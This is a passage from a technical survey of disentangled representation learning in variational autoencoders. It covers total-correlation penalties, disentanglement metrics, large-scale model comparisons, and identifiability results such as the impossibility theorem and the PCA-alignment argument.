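loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + γ · |KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) − C|,

the KL term has a target C instead of a price. With γ at 1000, the term stays close to its target. On dSprites, C rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, which gave each factor in turn a chance to settle in its own unit before the next became worth encoding. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* calls this version AnnealedVAE.

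The schedule reduces the harm to reconstruction quality because the code has plenty of capacity by the end of training. On a colored version of dSprites, Burgess and colleagues found the reconstructions hard to tell from the originals by eye. They describe the disentangling as "very robust", but support this only with traversals and give no disentanglement score. They also propose an explanation for why factors should line up with single units, though later proofs are more rigorous.

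### Splitting the KL term

By early 2018 two groups had independently traced the blur to one part of the KL term. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, give the fuller derivation. Number the N training images and let n be the number of an image picked at random. The encoder's cloud of codes for that image is q(z | n). Averaging the clouds over all images gives q(z), the distribution of codes across the dataset, and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of unit j alone. For any image and any code,

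log [q(z | n) / p(z)] = log [q(z | n) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / Πⱼ q(zⱼ)] + log [Πⱼ q(zⱼ) / p(z)],

because the intermediate terms cancel. The prior p(z) treats the units as independent, so the last term is a sum over units. The average of the left side over images and codes is the average KL term of the VAE, and averaging the right side splits it into

I(z; n) + KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

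- I(z; n) is the index-code mutual information, or how much a code reveals about which image it came from.
- The middle term is the total correlation. It is zero exactly when the units are statistically independent across the dataset.
- The last term measures how far each unit's overall distribution is from the prior.

The middle term, total correlation, is −½ log(1 − ρ²) for two jointly Gaussian units with correlation ρ. It is 0 when the units are uncorrelated, 0.14 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 at ρ = 0.9.

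A β above 1 increases the weight on all three terms. The extra weight on total correlation pushes the units toward independence, as intended. The extra weight on I(z; n) removes information about the image, which causes the blur. The obvious fix is to put the extra weight on total correlation alone.

### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds the penalty to the ordinary VAE loss:

loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) + γ · TC, where TC = KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ).

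Chen, Li and colleagues' β-TCVAE reweights the split version:

loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + I(z; n) + β · TC + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

Averaged over the dataset, these losses are the same when β = 1 + γ, because the ordinary KL term already contains the total correlation once. Computing the total correlation exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so the methods estimate it, each in a different way.

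FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each unit's values separately across the images. This preserves the distribution of each unit but removes any dependence between units. A discriminator then learns to tell the original codes from the shuffled ones. If D(z) is its estimated probability that z is an original code, the average of log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over original codes estimates the total correlation. Kim and Mnih found that the estimate was consistently too low, though the true value still fell during training. β-TCVAE needs no extra network because it estimates q(z) from the other images in the batch, using a simple but biased weighted formula.

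Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with β-VAE on dSprites at about the same reconstruction error, averaging ten runs per setting. They used a new disentanglement score that avoids a loophole in an earlier one. FactorVAE's best setting scored about 0.82 out of 1, compared with about 0.73 for β-VAE, but neither method captured shape reliably. On a second dataset of rendered 3D shapes, the best scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was only slightly lower, at 3,515 against 3,570.

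Chen, Li and colleagues got their best median scores from β-TCVAE, but about half of its runs on dSprites could still do poorly. In their tests with fully connected networks, FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites, whereas Kim and Mnih found the opposite with convolutional networks. Because the ranking changed with the type of layer, it is hard to attribute to the loss alone. Chen, Li and colleagues also found that removing the I(z; n) term made no significant difference, which supports their view that the weight on total correlation matters most.

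Low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that if every unit but one carries pure noise, the total correlation is zero, although the remaining unit may mix several factors. A code can also mix factors at zero total correlation without losing any information. Suppose pose and light are independent and have normal distributions with equal variance. Their sum and difference are then independent too, so a code that stores the sum in one unit and the difference in the other has zero total correlation, but neither unit represents pose or light alone.

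### DIP-VAE

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, had taken a simpler route a few months earlier. Their DIP-VAE leaves the VAE loss intact and adds a penalty on the covariances between units, which are easy to calculate from a batch. With M for the covariance matrix of the encoder's means μ(x) across images, the first version is

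loss = VAE loss + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Mᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Mᵢᵢ − 1)².

The λ₁ term pushes the covariance between different units toward zero. The network could achieve this by shrinking all the means, so the λ₂ term holds each unit's variance near 1. This keeps every unit active, so a factor may be split across several units when there are more units than factors. The second version, DIP-VAE-II, replaces M with the covariance of the noisy codes, so a unit that carries only noise can also satisfy the penalty.

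Covariance detects only linear relationships. If pose and light vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, their sum and difference have zero covariance but are not independent, since when the sum is 2, the difference must be 0. Unlike total correlation, DIP-VAE's added penalty does not detect this dependence.

Kumar and colleagues reported these results on dSprites. SAP is their own score, which is high when only one unit predicts each factor well.

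| Method | Higgins score (of 100) | SAP (of 1) | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 81.3 | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 98.7 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ₁ = 500 | 98.0 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-I has the best Higgins score for disentanglement and reconstructs images almost as well as the plain VAE. Its SAP score, however, is far below that of β-VAE at β = 60. Kumar and colleagues thought the traversals agreed with SAP, although every image from that β-VAE looked like "a hazy blob". The two models with high SAP scores, this β-VAE and DIP-VAE-II, both have several times the VAE's reconstruction error, so DIP-VAE-II eased the trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction without removing it.

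The table is also hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Higgins and colleagues gave β-VAE at β = 4 a score of 99.2 on the same images, but Kumar and colleagues gave it 80.7, no better than a plain VAE. The two teams used different classifiers to compute the score, and only the first reports discarding the lower half of its scores. The 18.5-point gap for nominally the same method is larger than most of the improvements these papers claimed.

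### What a traversal can show

A traversal is good at showing that a unit is not disentangled. If moving one unit changes both the pose and the hairstyle, the decoder is using that unit for both. A traversal that changes only one property is weaker evidence of disentanglement, because it covers one unit of one trained network, starting from a few images. In Chen, Li and colleagues' comparison on chairs, β-VAE's leg-style unit did not affect all chairs consistently, which a single row of pictures would not have revealed. As with DC-IGN, a traversal also does not test the encoder.

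Reporting only the best run makes the problem worse. If a method isolates a certain factor in 30% of its runs, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A researcher who shows the best of five will therefore usually show a success, even though most runs fail.

The range of the traversal also affects whether a unit looks disentangled. Chen, Li and colleagues list 15 attributes they found in CelebA using β-TCVAE, including baldness and face width. In the appendix, they label mustache and glasses as sharing a unit, and likewise smile and shadow. They explain that some attributes appear in only one direction of a unit, and they show only that direction for those attributes. A unit can therefore seem to control a single attribute over half of its range while the other half controls something else, in which case it is not disentangled by the definition of modularity.

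Kim and Mnih considered traversals too subjective and too slow for comparing algorithms reliably, since a fair comparison would need many images, many runs and several points during training. They also conceded that there was no alternative to traversals for photographs with unknown factors. The period's demonstrations on such photographs were therefore tested less rigorously than those on data with known factors.

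### Diffusion decoders and mixed codes

Researchers still build on ideas from 2016 to 2018. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) combines InfoGAN's mutual information reward with a total correlation penalty. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) applies the penalty to discrete codes, in which each unit takes one of a fixed number of values. Discrete codes may suit factors such as shape, which have no natural scale.

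Other methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that the capacity schedule that Burgess and colleagues set by hand is hard to control across datasets, and uses a diffusion model to raise the capacity automatically.

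In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) drop the independence penalty. Their encoder divides an image's code into K parts, and a diffusion decoder rebuilds the image from them. During training, they mix the codes of two images by choosing each part at random from one image or the other. They then decode the mixed code into a new image and apply two losses. The first uses a separate, pretrained diffusion model to penalize unrealistic images. For the second, they encode the new image and penalize the result unless it is closer to the mixed code than to the codes of other images. Without the second loss, the decoder could produce realistic images that don't depend on the code.

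The faces and lamps show why mixing should favor separate factors. Suppose both angles run from −90° to 90°, and an entangled code stores their sum and difference. A face at 90° with the lamp at 90° has the code (180, 0), and the same face with the lamp at −90° has the code (0, 180). Combining the first part of the first code with the second part of the second gives (180, 180), which represents a face turned 180°, showing the back of the head. No training image looks like that, so the realism loss is high. If the code stored pose and light separately, every mixture would be a possible scene. The pressure to separate the factors comes from the limits of each factor's range, so it does not require them to be statistically independent. However, each part in this method is a list of numbers, so success would mean a readable group of units rather than a readable single unit.

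Jung and colleagues report that their method has the best DCI among the attribute methods they compare. DCI is a score based on how a trained predictor uses the units to recover the factors. In the same comparison, on images of 3D car models, FactorVAE gets 0.906 out of 1 on the score Kim and Mnih designed but 0.161 on DCI, so it appears close to success or close to failure depending on the score used.

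## Comparing thousands of trained models

FactorVAE's two scores on the car images differ so much because they measure different properties. Six scores were in common use by 2018. All six require images whose true factors the researcher knows, so they suit rendered datasets such as dSprites better than photographs.

### How the scores work

Higgins and colleagues used the BetaVAE score to compare β-VAE with DC-IGN. In Locatello and colleagues' version, a researcher picks a factor, such as pose, and draws 64 pairs of images that all have the same pose and otherwise vary at random. For each latent unit, the researcher averages the absolute difference in its value between the two images across all pairs. In a modular code, only the units for pose show no difference. A linear classifier learns to predict the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

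Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score uses batches of 64 images that share the value of one factor. For each batch, it divides each unit's variance within the batch by that unit's variance over the whole dataset, then picks the unit with the smallest ratio. After many batches, it matches each unit to the factor that was most often fixed when that unit was picked. The score is the share of new batches in which the picked unit's matched factor is the one that was fixed.

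The other four scores start from a table with one entry for each pair of a unit and a factor. Write zⱼ for unit j, vₖ for factor k and K for the number of factors. Chen, Li and colleagues' mutual information gap, or MIG, fills the table with mⱼₖ = I(zⱼ; vₖ), the mutual information between unit and factor. For each factor, it compares the two most informative units:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ (largest mⱼₖ − second-largest mⱼₖ) / H(vₖ).

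The entropy H(vₖ) is the most that any unit could reveal about the factor, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Kumar and colleagues' SAP score makes the same comparison with aⱼₖ, the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts factor k from unit j alone:

SAP = (1/K) Σₖ (largest aⱼₖ − second-largest aⱼₖ).

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score uses the same table as MIG but takes one unit at a time. If θⱼ is the unit's largest entry, the unit scores

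1 − Σ mⱼₖ² / (θⱼ² (K − 1)),

where the sum runs over every factor except the one with the largest entry. The modularity score is the average over units.

DCI disentanglement, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, also takes one unit at a time. (DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.) A set of decision trees learns to predict each factor from the whole code, and the table records how important each unit is to each prediction. Let Pⱼₖ be the share of unit j's importance that comes from predicting factor k. The unit then scores

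Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ log Pⱼₖ,

with logarithms to base K, and the final score is an average that gives more weight to more important units. With two factors, a unit that matters only for pose scores 1, a unit with a 90:10 split scores 0.53, and a unit with an even split scores 0.

### A separated code and a mixed one

Suppose pose p and light l are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. If one unit stores p and the other stores l, the pose unit carries 1 bit of information about pose and the light unit carries none. The gap is 1 for pose and likewise for light, so the MIG is 1.

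Now suppose the units store p + l and p − l. A sum of 0 or 2 determines the pose, but a sum of 1, which occurs half the time, gives no information about it. The sum therefore carries half a bit of information about pose. The difference carries the same amount, so the gap for pose is 0. The gap for light is also 0, so the MIG is 0.

Two more codes show where MIG and modularity part ways. The calculation for the last row leaves out the empty unit.

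| Contents of the units | MIG | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|
| p; l | 1 | 1 |
| p + l; p − l | 0 | 0 |
| p; p; l | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2p + l; nothing | 1 | 0 |

The last code encodes both factors in one unit, yet its MIG is perfect because no other unit carries information about either factor. MIG and SAP reward compactness, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* explains, while the other four scores reward modularity. Ridgeway and Mozer say the FactorVAE score also measures compactness, but the code that stores pose twice would get a perfect FactorVAE score, since either pose unit would correctly indicate pose.

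Modularity matters more for reading single units, and *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of the scores, also prefers modularity for the applications it considers. But the scores meant to measure modularity have flaws too. The BetaVAE classifier can combine several units, so it can succeed even when no single unit is readable. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) tested the scores on artificial codes and found that a rotated code, with its factors lying along diagonals, got 0.96 on the BetaVAE score but 0.40 on DCI disentanglement and 0.17 on MIG. A code built to be entangled got 0.83 on the FactorVAE score. The near-perfect BetaVAE scores in the early papers are therefore weak evidence of readable units. DCI avoids this problem, but *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) points out that it is highly sensitive to settings such as the depth of the decision trees, which some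 earlier work did not tune.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on images of rendered 3D shapes that look about equally disentangled in traversals. The first has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement (0.77 versus 0.94). They recommend summarizing the table the way DCI does. Ideally, this would be done for both the trees' importances and mutual information, because the choice of table also changes how models rank.

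### The 12,000-model study

Each early paper compared a few methods under its own conditions. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues reimplemented six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. They used the same convolutional networks, ten latent units and 300,000 training steps for all six. Each method ran at six regularization strengths, which are values of the weight or capacity limit that distinguishes the method from an ordinary VAE. They trained each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the other chance events in training.

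The seven datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with random colors, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*, and three sets of rendered or photographed images showing cars, toys and simple shapes. This made 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models, which took the equivalent of about two and a half years on a single graphics processor.

Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of loss explained only 37% of the variance in scores, on average. Loss and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The ranges of scores for the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best across datasets and metrics.

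This weakens the evidence from earlier comparisons. Results from the best of several runs, or from ten runs with the worst half removed, may mostly reflect luck. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later note for practitioners by the same team, describes it as unclear which method to use and notes that choosing good settings and runs seems to matter more than the choice of method.

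### Labels and luck

Because so much depends on the run, a user needs a way to recognize a good one. Locatello and colleagues found some correlations between the disentanglement scores and quantities that require no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, but none consistent enough to guide a choice.

Another option is to find good settings on a labeled dataset and reuse them on an unlabeled one. To test this, the study repeatedly picked a score, a dataset and a seed at random, and found the method and strength with the highest score. It then compared that setting, at a different seed, with a randomly selected model. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

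| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Even in the easiest case, with labels for the same dataset, the choice lost about one time in five. When both the dataset and the score changed, it won only slightly more than half the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* repeats the test with an eighth dataset and reports win rates of 81.9% and 52.7% for these two cases.

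The 2019 paper also proves that identifying a disentangled code from unlabeled data requires further assumptions. In its experiments, the assumptions built into these six methods were not reliably sufficient.

### Uncorrelated samples, correlated means

Most of the losses penalize dependence between latent units in the noisy, sampled codes, but researchers usually use the means as the representation. Locatello and colleagues measured this dependence in both, using total correlation and treating the codes as normally distributed. Stronger regularization generally lowered total correlation in the sampled codes but raised it in the means. The clear exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means directly.

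Two units can have nearly uncorrelated sampled values even when their means are perfectly correlated. Suppose the two means are equal on every image but vary across images with a variance of 0.01, and each unit adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99. The sampled values then have a correlation of only 0.01, so a penalty on them has almost nothing to correct, while the means have a correlation of 1. Anyone reading the means would find that the two units carry identical information, even though the training objective had apparently succeeded.

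### Fewer labels for later tasks?

Researchers had often argued that a disentangled code should let a later system learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the true factors from each code, once with 100 labeled examples and once with 10,000, and divided the first accuracy by the second. If disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed, this ratio should be higher for models with better disentanglement scores, but it was not reliably higher. On dSprites, classifiers did predict the factors more accurately from the codes of higher-scoring models. However, the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains, which would help a classifier whether or not its units represent separate factors.

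The test covers only one possible task, recovering all the factors. It also includes few consistently disentangled models, and Locatello and colleagues say that better models might change the result.

### What the study left out

Locatello and colleagues list several limits of their study. Most of the images are synthetic, and their factors are few, independent and uniformly distributed. All the models share the same architecture, number of latent units, batch size and optimizer. They fixed the six strengths in advance, which prevented tuning toward a favored result but may have excluded the best value for some methods.

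The last limit could matter a lot. The study's β-VAE models stop at β = 16 and its DIP-VAE models at a penalty weight of 50, but Kumar and colleagues got their highest SAP scores with a β of 60 and a DIP-VAE-II weight of 500. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because two implementations can scale the terms of a loss differently, but some methods might do better than the study suggests. This limit does not affect the finding about seeds, which comes from comparing runs with identical settings.

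### Picking good runs by their resemblance

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), from the company where β-VAE originated, replied in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They proposed that disentangled representations resemble one another, while entangled ones differ both from these and from each other. If this is true, a user can train the same model with many seeds and keep the runs that resemble the others.

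Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), compares models in pairs. Let R(a, b) be the strength of the relationship between unit a of one model and unit b of the other, ignoring its sign. For each unit that carries information, UDR takes the largest of its relationships, r, and computes

r² / (sum of all the unit's relationships).

The average over both models' units is the score for the pair. Each model's final score is the median over its pairs.

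Suppose two runs both store pose in one unit and light in another, perhaps in a different order. Each unit has a correlation of 1 with one unit in the other run and 0 with the other, so the pair scores 1. If the second run instead stores the sum and difference, and the factors have equal variance, all four correlations have magnitude 0.71. Each unit then scores 0.5 / 1.41, or about 0.35. But two runs that both store the sum and difference would also score 1, so UDR depends on entangled runs differing from each other.

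Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four label-based scores, or 0.60 when they compared models across different settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR agreed with them almost as well as they agreed among themselves. This result is useful, but it partly reflects how loosely the label-based scores agree.

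Duan and colleagues also report limits. UDR cannot find a single good model among many bad ones, because no other model resembles the good one. It does not penalize models that miss some factors, and these often score higher than complete ones. It also requires training many copies of each model. In its favor, UDR does not need a researcher to decide which factors are the right ones. A color can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a label-based score marks down a model whose description differs from the one used in the labels.

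After UDR, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still called model selection without labels an open problem and proposed another method for it.

### Factors that vary together

In all the datasets so far, every combination of factors is equally common. Real attributes are seldom so well behaved. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, so a network trained on photographs of people might store a single "size" instead of height and foot length. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested this by making two factors vary together. They drew the values c₁ and c₂ with probability

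p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² ),

where α adjusts for the factors' different ranges. A small σ keeps the pair close to a line, and an infinite σ makes them independent. The unsupervised part of the experiment used the same six methods as the 2019 study and 2,880 models.

In the rendered 3D shapes, the researchers correlated object size with viewing angle. The table gives an entanglement score for this pair and the median score for all other pairs. A higher score means the two properties in a pair are harder to separate.

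| Correlation | Size and angle | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was much smaller on dSprites, where the score for the correlated pair rose from 0.11 to 0.17, and on images of a robot arm, where it rose from 0.16 to 0.20. In the strongly correlated shapes, one latent unit typically followed size and angle as they changed together and another followed departures from that pattern, which is essentially the code that stores a sum and a difference.

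The losses favor codes that mix correlated factors such as size and angle. They reward independent units, but if size and angle had separate, independent units, the decoder would generate combinations that never occur in the training data, so a mixed code fits the data better. Even the model with the best DCI score among the 180 trained on the strongest correlation mixed the two factors.

Träuble and colleagues warn that the usual scores can miss the problem because they average over all factors. That is a serious weakness for safety checks, which often concern one specific pair of factors, such as a face's pose and its lighting. With 100 labeled images, a linear correction to the two mixed units reduced the entanglement from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the medium one.

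### A real robot arm

To get real images with known factors, Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues built an enclosed stage where a robot arm held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes the resulting dataset, MPI3D. It contains 1,036,800 photographs, one for every combination of six colors, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colors and 40 positions of each of the arm's two joints. Two computer-generated copies, one simple and one realistic, show the same combinations.

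Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models with the same six methods. Some of the best models separated camera height, background color, object size and the arm's movements, though imperfectly. They did badly on some shapes and on similar colors such as olive and brown, probably because these change few pixels. A person could therefore read the background from a latent unit comparatively easily, but not the object's shape.

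Encoders trained on simulated images did poorly on photographs, although the realistic simulation is hard to tell from the photographs by eye. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020), β-TCVAE had a FactorVAE score of 0.58 when trained and tested on photographs, and the same score when trained and tested on the realistic simulation. It scored 0.36 when trained on the simulation and tested on photographs, and 0.34 when trained on photographs and tested on the simulation.

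Settings transferred better than trained encoders did. Gondal and colleagues found that the method and strength that worked best in the realistic simulation beat a random choice on real images 72% of the time, while those chosen in the simple simulation did so 78% of the time. Both figures are well above the 54.9% from the larger study, most likely because the three datasets show the same scene. The figures come from only three seeds per setting, so the simple simulation's apparent advantage may be chance. Still, simulation gives a team that can model its own camera and objects a practical way to choose settings, though not individual runs.

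### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) extended the tests beyond still images in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, comparing six methods on six datasets of video, sound and air-quality measurements. Their overall score averages up to ten measures and has a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Plain VAE | β-VAE | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated game characters | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
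| Moving 3D shapes | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| dSprites video, static version | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| dSprites video, dynamic version | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Melodies | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Air quality | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The team's own method, SSM-SKD, always gave the best result, though it tied with the plain VAE and β-VAE on air quality. The plain VAE did better than β-VAE on the moving shapes. The averages also obscure low modularity, which makes units harder to read. β-VAE had a mean compactness of 0.79 but a mean modularity of 0.26, and only SSM-SKD had higher modularity. Most of these methods gathered each factor into a few units without keeping other factors out of them.

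SSM-SKD failed on real video of people talking. The faces came out blurry, and an attempt to change only a person's sex also changed the background. Barami and colleagues saw similar problems with all the existing methods and attribute them mainly to the autoencoder designs the methods share.

Much of the field still relies on the older tests. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) reports MIG and DCI on toy datasets, following the 2019 study's procedure. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) tests on tabular data as well as the usual images, and finds that its own VAE variant best balances disentanglement and reconstruction overall. It also notes that the established scores still require known factors, and proposes a new index.

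General-purpose models that handle both images and text may make the labels easier to obtain. Barami and colleagues had such a model list the factors in the face videos and label them, then compared its labels with human labels on 100 samples. The labels matched every time for sex and 92% of the time for background, but only 72% of the time for lighting and 63% for shirt color. On two synthetic datasets, the six methods ranked almost the same with the model's labels as with the true labels. This approach could make it possible to score models on real video if the labeling model can recognize the factors of interest.

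## What can be proved about recovering factors from data

The 12,000-model study did not establish whether the six methods failed because unlabeled images lack the information needed to separate the factors or because the methods didn't use it. Proofs about identifiability can settle part of this question. The true factors are identifiable if every model that fits the data recovers them, up to harmless changes such as reordering the units or rescaling one of them. If they are not identifiable, two researchers with unlimited data and perfect training could end up with different factors and have no way to tell whose are right.

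### Turning the factors by 45 degrees

The oldest results come from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as two voices from two microphones that each pick up both. When every mixture is a weighted sum of the sources, ICA can recover everything but their order and scale, as long as at most one source has a normal distribution. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) states this classical result. A VAE does not meet the condition, because its prior makes every latent unit normal.

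Suppose that pose z₁ and light z₂ are independent and that each has a standard normal distribution. Now define two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2.

Up to scale and sign, this code stores the sum and difference of pose and light, which is equivalent to rotating the pose and light axes by 45°.

The probability density of a scene is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the scene's distance from the center of the graph. Turning the axes does not change that distance, since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂². So the new variables are also independent and standard normal.

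A decoder could draw perfect faces from two inputs, z₁ for pose and z₂ for light. A second decoder could take u₁ and u₂, which are z₁ and z₂ rotated by 45 degrees, so that each mixes pose and light equally. It would undo the rotation and then draw exactly as the first decoder does. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, both decoders produce the same distribution of faces, so no collection of faces, however large, favors one over the other.

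*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes recovering factors from data as an old problem in statistics, which can be solved in the linear case if the factors are not normally distributed. If they are uniform, for instance, their sum and difference are dependent, which reveals the mixing. The linear case does not cover images, because an image is not a weighted sum of factors such as pose and light.

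### The impossibility theorem

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the sources may mix in any way, there are always infinitely many solutions. One way to construct a solution from any two variables, such as people's height and foot length, is to keep height and replace foot length with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together still determine both measurements. The construction works equally well if we keep foot length and replace height with its percentile among people with the same foot length. Independence alone would therefore allow any observed variable, such as a single pixel in a photograph, to count as a hidden source, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

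Another construction extends the 45° turn to factors that are not normal. Suppose pose and light are independent and uniform. The construction converts each factor's percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, turns the axes by 45°, and converts the results back to percentiles. A scene with both factors at the 84th percentile has normal values of 1 and 1, which become 1.41 and 0 after the turn, or the 92nd and 50th percentiles. The new pair is also uniform and independent, so non-normal factors do not help recover the original pair when the mixing can be nonlinear.

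Locatello and colleagues turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. Let z be a list of at least two independent factors, with density p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the possible values of z to themselves, that meet two conditions:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z;
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every value of z.

Under the second condition, changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones, so the two descriptions are completely entangled.

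Suppose a method finds a code that follows z perfectly. The same images could have come from a world whose true factors are f(z), and in that world the code is completely entangled. The method receives the same images in both worlds and returns the same code, so it fails in at least one of them. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that this may not surprise readers who know the earlier work on ICA. They add to that work a rival description in which every factor is mixed with every other.

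### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns methods that must work however the data were generated, but a user needs a method to work only for the process that generated their own data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model has to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well, and the true factors have to be among the solutions it favors. A bias toward simple decoders, for example, would help only if the true factors have the simplest decoder.

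The theorem proves that equally good entangled solutions exist, but not that any particular network will learn one. The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. The theorem also does not apply when the training data include extra information, such as which images share a factor.

The successes of β-VAE therefore do not contradict the theorem, but they need an explanation. Rotating the code by 45° changes neither the prior nor the reconstruction error, so something else in the VAE must favor one orientation over another.

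### Why VAEs often line up anyway

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the preference to the noise. A VAE draws each latent unit's noise independently, so with two units, the cloud of possible codes for an image is an ellipse whose long and short axes lie along the units. A tilted ellipse would need correlated noise, which the standard design does not allow. The designers probably chose independent noise because it is easier to compute, hence the "accident" in the title.

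The argument from independent noise to aligned units has five steps.

1. Early in training, the latent units divide into active ones, which carry information and have a small σⱼ, and passive ones, which carry only noise and have no effect on the decoder's output. For the active units, σⱼ² is negligible, and the KL term is close to ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1). In Rolínek and colleagues' tests, this approximation stayed within 3% of the true value for more than 90% of training.
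2. The reconstruction error has two parts: the error from decoding the mean code, and the extra error that the noise adds. The remaining steps concern the extra error.
3. Because the noise is small, the decoder is nearly linear across the cloud. Its Jacobian describes it there, with one column cⱼ for each latent unit, listing how much each pixel changes when that unit moves slightly. Since the noise is independent across units, the extra error averages Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ², where ‖cⱼ‖ is the length of the column.
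4. If the means and the KL term stay fixed, so does the product of the standard deviations. Rolínek and colleagues compare this to a fixed budget of precision. The best way to spend it is to give less noise to units with longer columns, until every unit adds the same error. With two units, the smallest possible extra error is 2 ‖c₁‖ ‖c₂‖ σ₁ σ₂.
5. Turning the code changes the two columns but not the area of the parallelogram they span, which is ‖c₁‖ ‖c₂‖ sin α, where α is the angle between them. The product ‖c₁‖ ‖c₂‖ is therefore smallest when the columns are perpendicular.

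Two units have perpendicular columns when the products of their effects on each pixel add up to zero. So the noise favors a code in which different units change the image in perpendicular directions.

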